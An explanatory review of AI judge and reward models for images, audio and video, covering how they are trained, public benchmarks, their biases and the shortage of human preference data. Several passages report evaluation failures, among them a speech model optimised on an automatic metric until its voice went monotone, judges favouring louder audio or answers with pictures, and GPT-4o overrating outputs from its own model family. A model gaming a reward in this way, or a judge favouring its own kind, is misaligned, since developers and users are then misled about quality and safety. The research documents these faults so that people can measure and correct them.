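# Judge models for images, audio and video, and the shortage of preference data to train and test them

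## What a judge model does, and why pictures, sound and video make it harder

A judge model is an AI model that scores, compares or ranks the outputs of other models in place of a human rater. Judge models first became common for text, where a large language model is given a question and two candidate answers and picks the better one. Human raters are slow and must be paid, whereas a model that agrees with them often enough can make many thousands of these comparisons. Researchers have since extended judge models to systems that take in or produce images, speech, music and video. These judges are built on vision-language models (language models that also accept images), audio-language models (which accept sound) and omni-modal models (which accept several media at once).

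Developers use judges to measure models and to train them. To find out whether a new image generator beats the old one, a team can have a judge compare the two on a few thousand prompts. A judge used to train a model or select its outputs is called a reward model, whether it returns one number or a written opinion. In reinforcement learning, the model under training produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, also covers uses that leave the model unchanged. The simplest is best-of-N selection, which generates N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. A judge's errors do more harm in training than in measurement, because training pushes the model towards outputs that the judge wrongly scores highly.

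### Three forms of judgement, two kinds of task

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual forms of judgement for images. In pointwise judgement, the judge scores a single output, here from 1 to 5. In pairwise judgement, it chooses between two outputs or declares a tie, and in ranking it puts several in order. Each form needs its own measure of agreement with people: correlation for scores, the share of matching choices for pairs, and edit distance for rankings, which counts the changes needed to turn one order into the other. Scoring, unlike comparison, requires a steady sense of what a 3 or a 4 means. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, matched the human choice in 77.3 percent of pairs without ties, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.49 with human scores. Google's Gemini gave almost everything about 4 points.

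Newer models show the same difference. In *WorldReasonBench* (2026), a test built on generated video, the best pairwise judge agreed with people on 74.35 percent of pairs without ties, ahead of every pointwise variant. One advantage of pointwise judging is that it gives each video its own score, which a training algorithm can use.

Judging tasks also differ in what the judge has to examine. In an understanding task, the model being judged answers in text about an image, sound or video. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about what a kayaker in a photograph is wearing, where the judge must check a few words against the picture. In a generation task, the request is text and the outputs are pictures, recordings or films, so the judge must examine two of them and weigh each against the request. Some tasks mix the two. Image editing takes a picture as input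 and produces another, and a spoken conversation has sound as both input and output. Because these tasks differ, a good record at judging written answers about sound is weak evidence that a model can judge a synthetic voice.

### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models learn from preference pairs. A preference pair consists of one prompt, two candidate outputs and a label saying which is better. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule that also serves to predict sports results from the strength of the teams, connects such labels to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs, then

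P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) gives the second form. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the training rule from there. Training looks for the scores that make the human labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs,

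loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose a judge gives image A a score of 1.2 and image B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is 0.69, so the judge predicts a 69 percent chance that a person prefers A. If the label is A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the label is B, which the judge gave a probability of 0.31, the loss is 1.17, so training corrects the scores more strongly.

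The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69 percent, and a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. The label also doesn't record why the rater preferred one item. If a rater chose a portrait for its light despite a malformed hand, the loss raises the score of the whole portrait without separating the light from the hand.

A scalar judge is usually a language model with a small added layer that turns the model's internal representation of the last token into one number. The construction is the same for a vision-language or audio-language model, except that the picture or recording goes in along with the text.

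A generative judge writes its reasons (a rationale) and then its verdict. A general model can do this without extra training, given instructions, the prompt and the two outputs, but training can improve it. In the method that Wang and colleagues describe, reinforcement learning gives the judge one point for following the required format and another when its verdict matches the human label. This still requires preference pairs, because the verdict is checked against their labels.

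Researchers have not settled which design works better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that generative judges tend to score lower than scalar ones on tests of text reward models, while Wang and colleagues report that work on images and video has moved towards generative judges. A developer can at least inspect a generative judge's rationale, but the rationale does not guarantee that the verdict follows from the input.

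### Why other media are harder

A text judge receives the exact words it has to assess, but a judge of pictures or sound must perceive a flaw before it can decide how much the flaw matters. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) separated the two steps. They took correct answers to questions about images and had a model alter a visible detail, such as a colour, a count or a position, while leaving the reasoning intact. The judge then compared the original answer with the altered one. They also asked the judge the visual question directly. When the judge did not favour the original and also got the visual question wrong, they counted the error as misperception. When it did not favour the original but got the visual question right, they concluded that it had followed the response text over its own reading of the image.

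Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, misjudged 30.5 percent of these pairs, 14.0 percent because it misperceived the image and 16.4 percent because it followed the text. *FLEX-Judge* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained a version of the model specifically to judge, which lowered these rates to 9.4 and 14.1 percent. Sharper image recognition alone would have removed fewer than half of either model's errors. When Park and colleagues damaged both the reasoning and the visual detail, ordinary judges picked the right answer more than 80 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell by more than ten points when only the visual detail was wrong, because they had been relying on clues in the prose.

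These are small models, and larger ones may perceive more. *MJ1* (2026) attributes the lag of image judges behind text judges to how models process visual evidence, not to their size, but that claim is too strong as stated. On the test in Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2026), *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL agreed with people 59.0 percent of the time, compared with 50.9 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version. But the newer Qwen3-VL did slightly worse at 235 billion parameters than at 32 billion, so size is at best an unreliable remedy. Speech judges also have perceptual problems. For example, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, found that the six they tested tended to reward louder audio.

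In mathematics and programming, a developer can often manage without a judge, because a program can compare the final answer or run the code. Hu and colleagues point out that images are hard to check this way. Speech can be partly checked, because software can transcribe a synthetic voice and count the wrong characters. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) rewarded a Korean text-to-speech model for a low character error rate and for a high likelihood score from Whisper, the speech-recognition model that transcribed its output. The error rate fell from 2.90 to 2.20 percent, the lowest of any system in the test. But in blind comparisons by listeners, the model's Elo rating, which ranks systems by their wins and losses, fell from 1150.1 to 753.7, also the lowest of any system, because the voice had become monotone. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that large means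 the new version would lose to the old one about ten times for every win.

Adding a reward for resembling the target speaker pushed the error rate much higher, to 42.63 percent, because many utterances no longer ended. Training on human preferences did help. After two rounds with 200 preference pairs each, the rating was 1190.1 and the error rate was 3.60 percent. The test set held only 50 call-centre samples, and 27 listeners cast 596 votes, so small differences between systems mean little, but the collapse is too large to dismiss for that reason.

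The Korean model also shows that intelligibility and natural intonation can conflict. Such conflicts are common outside text. An image editor must make the requested change and leave everything else alone, and an edit can succeed at one by failing at the other. For spoken replies, *Hearing Between the Lines* (Chandra, Miller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes content, voice quality and paralinguistics, which covers tone, emphasis, emotion and other features of delivery. Most datasets combine these into a single overall label. When experts relabeled part of S2S-Arena, a benchmark of speech-to-speech systems, for the paper, they found the delivery of both replies unacceptable in about 55 percent of the examples. The original procedure had still required raters to pick a winner. A scalar judge trained on those labels would learn to score one bad delivery above another.

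Sound and video are also harder to compare because they play out over time. A rater can glance back and forth between two pictures or two paragraphs, but must hear two recordings one after the other. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) required raters to play each clip in full before replaying any of it, and found that the second clip received higher ratings. Raters of written text showed the same tendency when the answers appeared in sequence, so the likely cause is the order rather than the sound. Researchers can avoid the problem for text by showing the answers side by side, but for recordings they have to vary the order and correct for it. Video has the same problem, and a flaw in a video may last less than a second.

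### What a transcript leaves out

A text judge can assess a picture from a caption or speech from a transcript, but the words may omit what is being judged. Chandra and colleagues describe a judge of transcripts as "blind to crucial non-linguistic speech cues such as sarcasm and emotion". People also judge replies differently when they hear them. Broukhim and colleagues had one group read pairs of replies and another hear a synthetic voice speak them, and the two groups favoured the same reply for 53 of 100 prompts, hardly better than chance.

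*StanceBench* (Wang, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse a judge does with a transcript than with the recording. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B judged whether speakers sounded warm, sincere, domineering and so on. Without the sound, the correlation between its warmth ratings and human ones fell from 0.81 to 0.24, but the human ratings covered only 122 clips across nine traits, or about fourteen per trait. The losses were smaller in a larger comparison that used the role each actor had been given as the correct answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the judge's score for telling sincere from manipulative speakers fell from 0.71 to 0.63, and its score for warmth fell from 0.74 to 0.69. The judge did better with the transcript on one trait, whether a speaker stays calm in a conflict.

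So access to the sound does not always help. On SpeakBench, another set of human comparisons between spoken replies, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human choice 59.8 percent of the time from transcripts and 51.4 percent from audio. Chandra and colleagues attribute the gap to the labels, which they think give too much weight to content. This can only be part of the explanation, because after their experts relabelled the pairs separately for each quality, the audio judge was right about delivery in 21.4 percent of cases, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

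*MTalk-Bench* (2025) found much the same with other models. When GPT-4o Realtime and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged tone and background sound from raw audio, their verdicts correlated with human ones at 0.10 and 0.04. Claude Sonnet 4, working from transcripts that noted laughter and similar cues, reached 0.89 on tone. Text can evidently carry such information if a person or a model first listens to the audio and writes the cues down. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge audio better.

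### The claim of scarcity

Judge models for images, audio and video need human comparisons for training and further comparisons for testing. In 2025 Ko and colleagues claimed that too few multimodal preference datasets were public for anyone to evaluate and train judges systematically, and that the result was often "heavy reliance on proprietary models or benchmarks". They objected to that reliance because of its cost and the lack of transparency and control. A company can change a commercial model without notice, which also changes any judge that uses it. Their example is GPT-4V, whose scores correlated with human scores at 0.49 when Chen and colleagues tested it, but at 0.42 in a later run of the same benchmark.

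According to the paper, judges for language and images had advanced because of the data available, while the shortage was worst for audio, thermal images, 3D shapes and molecules. Researchers were even using GPT-4o to grade answers about molecular structures, which it cannot take as input.

In March 2026, the *MSRL* paper by Wang and colleagues made a similar complaint, describing a "profound scarcity" of good human-annotated preference data for multimodal models. For text, they could use a public set of about a million labelled examples. Both teams were presenting methods that need little multimodal data, which gave them a reason to stress the lack of it. Their claims also differ slightly. Ko and colleagues wrote about what data is public, while Wang and colleagues wrote about what humans have labelled and how much of it there is, so a dataset can meet one criterion without meeting the other.

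## Public benchmarks for judges of images

Someone who needs an image judge can start with a general vision-language model and measure how often it agrees with people on a public benchmark, which is a set of labelled preference pairs. To build one, researchers collect prompts, have several models respond to each, and ask raters which of two responses is better. They usually drop pairs that are too easy or that divide the raters. The judge is given each prompt and its two responses without the label. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the response that people preferred, so guessing gives about 50 percent.

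Position bias, a tendency to prefer a response because it comes first or second, can distort this figure. If the better response came first in 60 percent of the pairs, a judge that always picked the first would score 60 percent. Hu and colleagues therefore have the judge compare every pair twice, once in each order, and count the two verdicts separately. A judge that always picks the first response is then right once and wrong once on every pair, so it scores 50 percent.

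Partial position bias pulls a score towards 50 percent in the same way. A judge that recognises the better response in 40 percent of pairs and picks the first one in the rest will score 70 percent, because it is right on those pairs and on half of the remaining 60 percent. A scalar judge scores each response alone, so the order cannot affect it. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) therefore treats one comparison as equivalent to testing both orders, and gives half a point for an exact tie.

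### The first benchmarks

MLLM-as-a-Judge, a 2024 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, tested models as judges of written answers about images. It used 4,414 images with instructions from 14 datasets, and six of the researchers labelled the answers. Models matched people best when choosing between two answers, and these choices were also the most repeatable. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4V six times on the same material and counted a result as consistent when more than half of the runs agreed. It was consistent on 67.5 percent of pairs, 61.1 percent of scores and 41.8 percent of rankings. Padding an answer without changing its meaning raised GPT-4V's score by an average of 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Some pairs could also be judged without the image. On a sample of pairs, GPT-4V agreed with people 86.8 percent of the time without the image or a description of it.

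Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) built *VL-RewardBench* to have harder pairs. They had four small open models judge each pair from existing image preference datasets three times, in random order, and kept the 3,785 pairs that all four got wrong by majority vote. Human checkers then removed pairs with doubtful labels or unclear differences, which left 932. Another 318 pairs, on mathematics and academic subjects, were made separately. Commercial models wrote the answers, GPT-4o proposed which was better, and people checked the proposal against the known solution. For scoring, a judge votes five times on each pair, again in random order, and its majority vote counts as its answer.

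On VL-RewardBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o scored highest, with 62.5 and 62.4 percent averaged over the three types of task. Qwen2-VL-72B, a much larger model than the four used to filter the pairs, scored 43.0 percent, which looks worse than guessing. The selection of pairs probably explains much of this. When several small models all get a pair wrong, they share some habit that favors the worse answer, and a larger model with the same habit will score below chance. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four filter models, scored 19.1 percent on the pairs about hallucination (answers that describe things absent from the picture), which it had helped to select, but 51.1 percent on the reasoning pairs, which it had not. A low score on VL-RewardBench is therefore weak evidence about how a judge handles ordinary pairs.

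Another problem caused by the benchmark's age is overlap with training data. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* points out that 326 of the benchmark's 1,247 pairs overlap with RLAIF-V, a public training set. A judge trained on that set has already been trained on about a quarter of the test.

### Multimodal RewardBench

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, February 2025) is a broader test with 5,211 triplets, each made up of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. It covers long descriptions, specialist knowledge, mathematics, code, safety and short questions about pictures. Experts labelled the long answers and checked the reasoning in the knowledge and mathematics questions, which together account for 2,421 triplets. The other 2,790 rely on the answer keys of existing datasets and use a wrong answer as the rejected one. Only 654 triplets test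 preference between answers that are both right or both wrong, so the benchmark mostly measures whether a judge can recognise a correct answer.

The raters often disagreed even about whether an answer was correct. In early trials, all three agreed only 61 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 75 percent after Yasunaga and colleagues told them to look for major errors and omissions and ignore ambiguous details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil.

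The best judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 72.0 percent overall, but their results varied greatly by subject. Both exceeded 85 percent on short questions about pictures, while the highest score any judge achieved on whether a meme was hateful was Claude's 60.6 percent. The licence on the memes kept Yasunaga and colleagues from releasing them, so other developers cannot repeat that test from the public files. The public version has 4,711 triplets, and an overall score on it is not directly comparable with the published 72.0 percent.

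### Multimodal RewardBench 2

All the benchmarks above test judges of text about images. Multimodal RewardBench 2, by Hu and colleagues, also tests judges of the images that models produce. It has four tasks with 1,000 pairs each, and 23 models and agents supplied the responses. In the text-to-image task, the judge compares two pictures made from the same description. In the editing task, it sees one to three original pictures, an instruction and two edited results. In the interleaved generation task, responses contain text and pictures in sequence, as in an illustrated story or a how-to guide. The fourth task, multimodal reasoning, consists of visual problems with known answers, and a response may include sketches that the model drew while working.

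For the three generation tasks, Hu and colleagues first removed the easy pairs. Nine models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5, judged each pair in both orders, and Hu and colleagues dropped a pair if at least 90 percent of the 18 verdicts (17 or more) agreed. Three professional raters, who did not know which model had made which output, then compared each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. Hu and colleagues discarded pairs whose ratings differed by more than four points, pairs whose average rating was close to the middle of the scale, and pairs whose majority vote was a tie. Of the roughly 5,900 pairs the raters compared, 3,000 remained. On those, the raters agreed 95.6 percent of the time, excluding ties.

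For the reasoning pairs, raters instead checked individual responses that had reached the right answer. A response could be the preferred one only if all three raters found its reasoning free of major errors. The rejected response either has the wrong answer or reaches the right one through reasoning that all three found faulty.

The table gives the accuracy of several general models as judges, in percent.

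| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |

Many existing benchmarks use GPT-4o as their evaluator. Hu and colleagues conclude that it is no longer fit to assess leading models, and its reasoning score supports them, since it was hardly better than guessing. Asking a judge the same question nine times and taking the majority answer added only about one percentage point for the GPT and Gemini models tested and nothing for Qwen3-VL.

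For choosing a reward model, a judge's accuracy on pairs from the same generator is more relevant than its average, because best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning compare outputs of one model, which tend to be similar. On text-to-image pairs, Gemini 3 Pro was right 70.4 percent of the time when both images came from the same generator and 79.7 percent when they came from different ones. Judges of this quality are still useful for selection. When GPT-5 picked the best of eight responses, GPT-4o's accuracy on EMMA, a test of visual reasoning, rose from 32 to 45 percent. In all four tasks, judges' benchmark scores correlated above 0.8 with the quality of the outputs they selected, although each comparison included at most seven judges.

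Reward models trained on human preferences did worse than the best general models. On text-to-image, ImageReward, from 2023, scored 54.0 percent, PickScore 58.6 and the newer HPSv3 60.2. Hu and colleagues suspect that several of these models were trained on the output of early image generators and judge images from current ones poorly. Preference training did improve reward models over the models they were built on. EditReward scored 67.2 percent on edits of a single image, compared with 57.8 for its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 66.4 for the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B. The gap between reward models and the best general models is therefore partly due to the reward models being smaller and older.

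A smaller trained model has since narrowed the gap. In September 2026, the nine-billion-parameter reward model in *Think Before You Score* (2026) scored 67.9 percent on the text-to-image pairs, above GPT-4.1 and every open model in the paper's comparison but below GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. That figure excludes pairs in which the model gave both images the same score, which may inflate it.

### The pull of pictures, and the effect of the filters

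In some reasoning pairs, one response contains pictures and the other only text. Every judge that Hu and colleagues analysed favoured the response with pictures. GPT-5 was right 88.2 percent of the time when the better response had pictures, but only 38.9 percent when it was plain text, a difference of 49.3 points. The difference was 27.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.9 for Gemini 3 Pro, so newer models may be less susceptible. Overall accuracy hides this bias because gains on one kind of pair offset losses on the other. Using such a judge as a reward could teach a model to add pictures whether or not they help.

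Hu and colleagues removed pairs on which nine judges nearly all agreed. This makes the test harder than everyday work, so accuracy on ordinary pairs is probably higher than in the table. The filter may also hide mistakes that all the judges share. If all nine preferred a glossy picture with a fault that any person would notice, the pair was removed before a person saw it. Hu and colleagues argue that the high threshold confines the filter to trivial cases. Their claim has some support, because if just two weak judges change their verdicts when the order of the pair is reversed, agreement falls to 16 of 18 verdicts, or 89 percent, and the pair stays in.

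The human filter probably matters more. Hu and colleagues dropped about half of the rated pairs because the raters disagreed or had no clear preference. The 95.6 percent agreement therefore applies to pairs selected for agreement, and two people would agree less often on randomly chosen pairs. The gap of about twenty points between Gemini 3 Pro and people is a real shortfall on clear cases, but the benchmark does not measure how a judge compares with an individual rater when opinions differ.

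### Several criteria for one pair

Criteria can also conflict in written answers about images. For example, one description of a photograph may cover more of the scene, while another invents fewer details. To build *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) had raters judge pairs of answers on one criterion at a time, such as completeness, factual accuracy or clarity. The benchmark has 425 prompts and 1,425 judgements. It mainly keeps pairs on which the criteria favour different answers, so it does not show how often criteria conflict in ordinary use.

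The best judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right on every criterion for 32.8 percent of the open-ended prompts and 53.2 percent of the reasoning prompts. The first figure is low mostly because errors on individual criteria add up. An open-ended prompt has 3.3 labelled criteria on average, and o4-mini was right on about 70 percent of individual criteria. If its errors were independent, it would get every criterion right on about 31 percent of prompts (0.70^3.3). Guessing would do so on about 10 percent.

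UnifiedReward, a judge trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, detected a trade-off in only 16.5 percent of the open-ended prompts that contained one, compared with 36.1 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B without that training. It usually named the same winner whichever of the conflicting criteria it had to apply. Xiong and colleagues attribute this weakness in trained judges to training on overall preferences. But R1-Reward, another judge trained from the same model, detected 45.6 percent, so the effect depends on the training method. A developer who wants separate verdicts on accuracy and style needs to test for them, since good overall agreement does not guarantee them.

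### A judge from late 2026

None of the commercial models discussed so far dates from the second half of 2026. Two papers from that autumn use Multimodal RewardBench 2 but compare against older models. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* uses GPT-4o, and *Think Before You Score* uses GPT-4.1. Better evidence on a recent judge comes from pixel art, a narrow field in which every pixel of a small image matters.

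*PixelBench* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) tested 12 models on 100 tasks, 75 for new pictures and 25 for edits, including short animations. Ten raters with professional backgrounds in art ranked the 12 results for every task. GPT-6 Astra, with reasoning effort set very high, scored each of the 1,200 works separately on a scale of 0 to 100, which gave a second ranking. Hong and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

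They calibrated the judge in stages, using earlier artworks to settle the instructions. The simplest version, which asked for an overall score, already reached a tau of 0.528 on the 100 tasks. They then added a transparent margin, which shifts the dots relative to the blocks in which a vision model processes an image. Next they added a written rubric for each type of subject and a reference picture for the same task. The final version reached 0.557, which corresponds to agreement on the order of about 78 percent of pairs. The improvement is modest, and the uncertainty ranges of the first and last versions overlap.

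To compare the judge with people, Hong and colleagues left out one rater at a time and measured how closely that rater matched the average ranking of the other nine. The ten raters scored between 0.465 and 0.649, with an average of 0.578. The judge scored 0.554 against the same averages, higher than three of the ten raters. It agreed more closely with people on the overall ranking of the 12 models across all tasks, where its ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.958, compared with 0.980 between two random halves of the raters. Unlike Multimodal RewardBench 2, this comparison includes cases on which people disagree, which helps to explain why the judge comes so close to the raters.

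These results have several limitations. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the 12 artists and gave its own work the highest average score, though nine of the ten raters also put it first. Eight of the raters saw the same reference pictures as the judge, which may have brought their opinions closer together. Claude Opus 5's agreement with the raters was 0.058 lower, but it ran at a low reasoning setting, so the result does not establish which model is the better judge. Every ranking compared works by different models, which Hu and colleagues found easier to judge than several outputs from one model.

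### Judging whether an answer is safe

Judges' agreement with people on quality does not carry over to safety. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) tested two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, on responses to pictures paired with risky questions. In one example, the picture shows a train and the user asks whether to jump in front of "this". Two native Japanese speakers rated about 400 responses from five models on a five-point scale, and a third settled disagreements. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as unsafe.

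Given the picture but no reference answer, Gemini found 32 percent of the unsafe responses and GPT-4o found 34 percent. Without the picture, the figures were 28 and 24 percent. With both the picture and a human-written reference answer, Gemini found 48 percent and GPT-4o found 70 percent, but only 30 percent of the responses GPT-4o flagged were unsafe. GPT-4o had begun to penalise safe but curt answers, such as a bare "no", because they were less complete than the reference.

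The raters found only about one response in nine unsafe, roughly forty in all, so these percentages are imprecise. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because a judge that called every response safe would be right almost 90 percent of the time without catching any unsafe ones. GPT-4o scored responses from GPT-5, a model in its own family, 0.85 points higher than people did, its largest overestimate for any of the five models. Gemini scored all five higher than people did. Stronger judges were available by November 2026, and the study does not show whether GPT-6 Astra or its rivals would miss as many unsafe responses.

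### What the public benchmarks leave out

Ko and colleagues' 2025 complaint about the lack of public data for testing judges no longer holds for still images. Image editing alone now has several public tests. According to *RubricRM* (2026), two of them share the name EditReward-Bench, and the one that accompanies the EditScore reward model has 3,072 human-labelled pairs across 13 kinds of edit. *CheckDistill* (2026) also uses MER-Bench, in which a judge must order up to four edits. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) separates three questions: whether an edit follows the instruction, whether it preserves the rest of the picture, and whether the result looks good. Judges did worse on the second and third than on the first.

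*RubricRM* reports that GenAI-Bench, an older and common test for judges of generated images, contains samples with mismatched images or wrong labels, and it includes results on a verified version as well. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the text-to-image prompts in Multimodal RewardBench 2 as generally simpler than those of real users, which tend to combine more requirements. The evidence is indirect, since the paper infers this from smaller gains on those prompts than on its own set. If the description is right, a judge may do worse on a long commercial brief than its benchmark score suggests.

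Coverage of languages and cultures is thin. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge under Multilingual, Multimodal and Multi-domain Constraints* introduced PolyVis, a benchmark that tests judges in 12 languages. Their performance depended on the combination of language, task and model, so a judge's score in English may not predict how well it does in another language. Hu and colleagues say that Multimodal RewardBench 2 does not yet cover safety, bias, multilingual prompts or longer exchanges. Developers whose products depend on any of these, or on a house style that outside raters have never seen, will still have to label some pairs of their own.

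## Public benchmarks for judges of video, speech and music

Public benchmarks for judges of video and sound are newer and mostly smaller than those for image judges. Their labels also vary more in meaning. Some record which output people preferred, while others record which answer was correct or which recording was of a human voice. A judge can match the correctness and human-voice labels without accurately predicting which outputs people prefer.

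### Written answers about video

Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, built the Video Understanding Reward Bench (VURB) to test judges of written answers to questions about video. They criticized four earlier sets on several grounds. The sets had only 25 to 1,559 video pairs each. Answers in the largest, VideoRewardBench, averaged 104 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas current video models write out long reasoning before they answer. Three of the four sets also showed the judge each pair in only one order, which leaves position bias in the score.

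VURB has 2,100 pairs of responses to questions about 440 videos, nearly half of which last a minute or less. The questions come from eight existing video benchmarks and have known answers. Five models answered them with their reasoning written out, and a small language model compared their final answers with the key. Each pair has one response with the right answer and one with a wrong answer, and their lengths differ by at most about a quarter, so a judge gains little by picking the longer one. Three annotators then read the original 2,450 pairs and removed any in which at least one of them found that a response's reasoning did not fit its answer. The annotators did not choose the winners, so VURB tests whether a judge can recognise a wrong answer about a video, but hardly tests whether it can tell which of two correct answers people would rather read.

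The judge compares each pair eight times, with the two responses in random order, and gets credit only if it picks the right response more often than the wrong one. GPT-5.2 was the best general model, at 62.9 percent. VideoDRM, a scalar reward model that Wei and colleagues trained, scored 63.8 percent, but the 0.9-point gap is within sampling error for 2,100 pairs.

Wei and colleagues compare these scores with a chance level of 50 percent. For judges that compare two responses, their rule for ties makes the real chance level lower, because four votes against four count as a failure. A judge that tossed a coin would win at least five of the eight votes with probability

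(56 + 28 + 8 + 1) / 256 = 36 percent,

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get five, six, seven or eight votes right. With only two votes, the coin would score 25 percent. FLEX-Judge scored 26.2 percent with two votes and 37.3 percent with eight, so it was in effect guessing. R1-Reward and LLaVA-Critic-R1, two judges trained on images, scored 49.8 and 47.9 percent. That looks no better than chance against a level of 50, but it is well above 36.

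A scalar judge almost never produces a tie, so its chance level really is 50 percent. The rule therefore gives VideoDRM a small advantage over GPT-5.2 that is unrelated to the videos. An odd number of votes, like the five that Li and colleagues use in VL-RewardBench, would remove this advantage.

VideoDRM also learned from pairs made in much the same way as the test's, some of them with the same models. It did about as well on the older VideoRewardBench, scoring 64.7 percent to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 63.6. Wei and colleagues also had VideoDRM choose among eight answers to each question from Video-Holmes, a video reasoning test whose training questions had supplied some of VideoDRM's training data. On questions where the eight included both right and wrong answers, accuracy rose from 44.7 to 63.5 percent.

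### Answers about a hundred hours of video

VURB's longest videos last about an hour. *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) tests judges on video collections of about 100 hours each, covering seven subjects such as history and drama. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash watched two segments from different parts of a collection and wrote a question that required both, with a correct answer several paragraphs long. It then rewrote the answer four times with increasingly serious visual errors, such as a wrong colour or gesture, that a reader of the transcript should not be able to detect. Any two of the five versions can form a pair, and the judge should prefer the one with milder errors or none. Models from other families checked the questions and answers. The set has 630 pairs and cost $352 to build.

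A program chose the winners, so confidence in the labels depends on a check of 152 pairs, in which human annotators agreed with the intended winner 93.0 percent of the time. The best judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 75.4 percent, followed by Qwen-3.8-Max at 73.9 and GPT-5.6 Terra at 72.5. Islam and Song present the difference between 75.4 and 93.0 as the gap between judges and people. But the human check cost about $4.70 per pair, almost certainly too little to pay anyone to search 100 hours of video. The 93.0 percent agreement is good evidence that the labels are sound, but it is a poor baseline for judges that have to search the video themselves.

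The judges also saw only part of the collection. A search program selected the 64 half-minute chunks that best matched the question and passed on two frames from each, along with the sound or a transcript. Islam and Song examined 100 pairs that the four strongest judges got wrong. In about 61 percent, the search had missed the deciding evidence, and in another 15 percent it had found the right chunk but the two frames didn't show the deciding moment. The judge misread a frame it received in only 6 percent. Better search may still help less than these figures suggest. When Islam and Song confined the search to the two correct segments, the accuracy of three weaker judges rose by only 3.2 to 6.1 points.

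Judges scored 2 to 7 points lower when either the frames or the transcript was removed. That is a surprisingly small drop for the frames, since the answers in a pair are supposed to differ only in visual details. The reason may be the filter for answers that are too easy to rank from text alone. Islam and Song rejected a set of five answers only if two models, working without the video, both put all five in the right order. A model could judge most of the individual pairs correctly without getting the whole order right, so the benchmark probably still contains some pairs that can be judged from their wording. The main test also shows each pair in a fixed order, and some weaker judges reversed about half of their verdicts when the two answers were swapped.

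Neither benchmark includes generated video. Developers of video generators have to use sets such as WorldReasonBench.

### Speech: good rankings from unreliable verdicts

*AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well general audio-language models judge speech without extra training. In each of its six detailed tests, the model compares two clips. In three of them, it judges whether two pronunciations of a word match, which speaker talks faster, or whether both clips come from the same person. In the other three, it picks the clip that sounds better; these cover synthetic English, Mandarin in noise and synthetic Thai.

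Manakul and colleagues joined the two clips into a single recording, with a pause or a tone between them, instead of uploading them as separate files, as is usual. They reasoned that a model compares sounds more easily in one continuous stream than when switching between audio and text. With separate files, GPT-4o-Audio correctly judged whether pronunciations matched 46.0 percent of the time, slightly below chance. Joining the clips raised this to 66.0 percent. Adding four solved examples to the audio as well brought the average over the six tests to 66.9 percent, compared with 60.2 percent for the plain method and 76.2 percent for two human listeners.

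The scores behind this average vary widely. On the naturalness of English voices, the judge and the human listeners both scored 71.0 percent. On speaking rate, the judge scored 55.3 percent and the listeners scored 77.8 percent. When Manakul and colleagues presented the speaking-rate pairs in both orders without joining the clips, GPT-4o-Audio called the second clip faster in both orders for 49.2 percent of the pairs.

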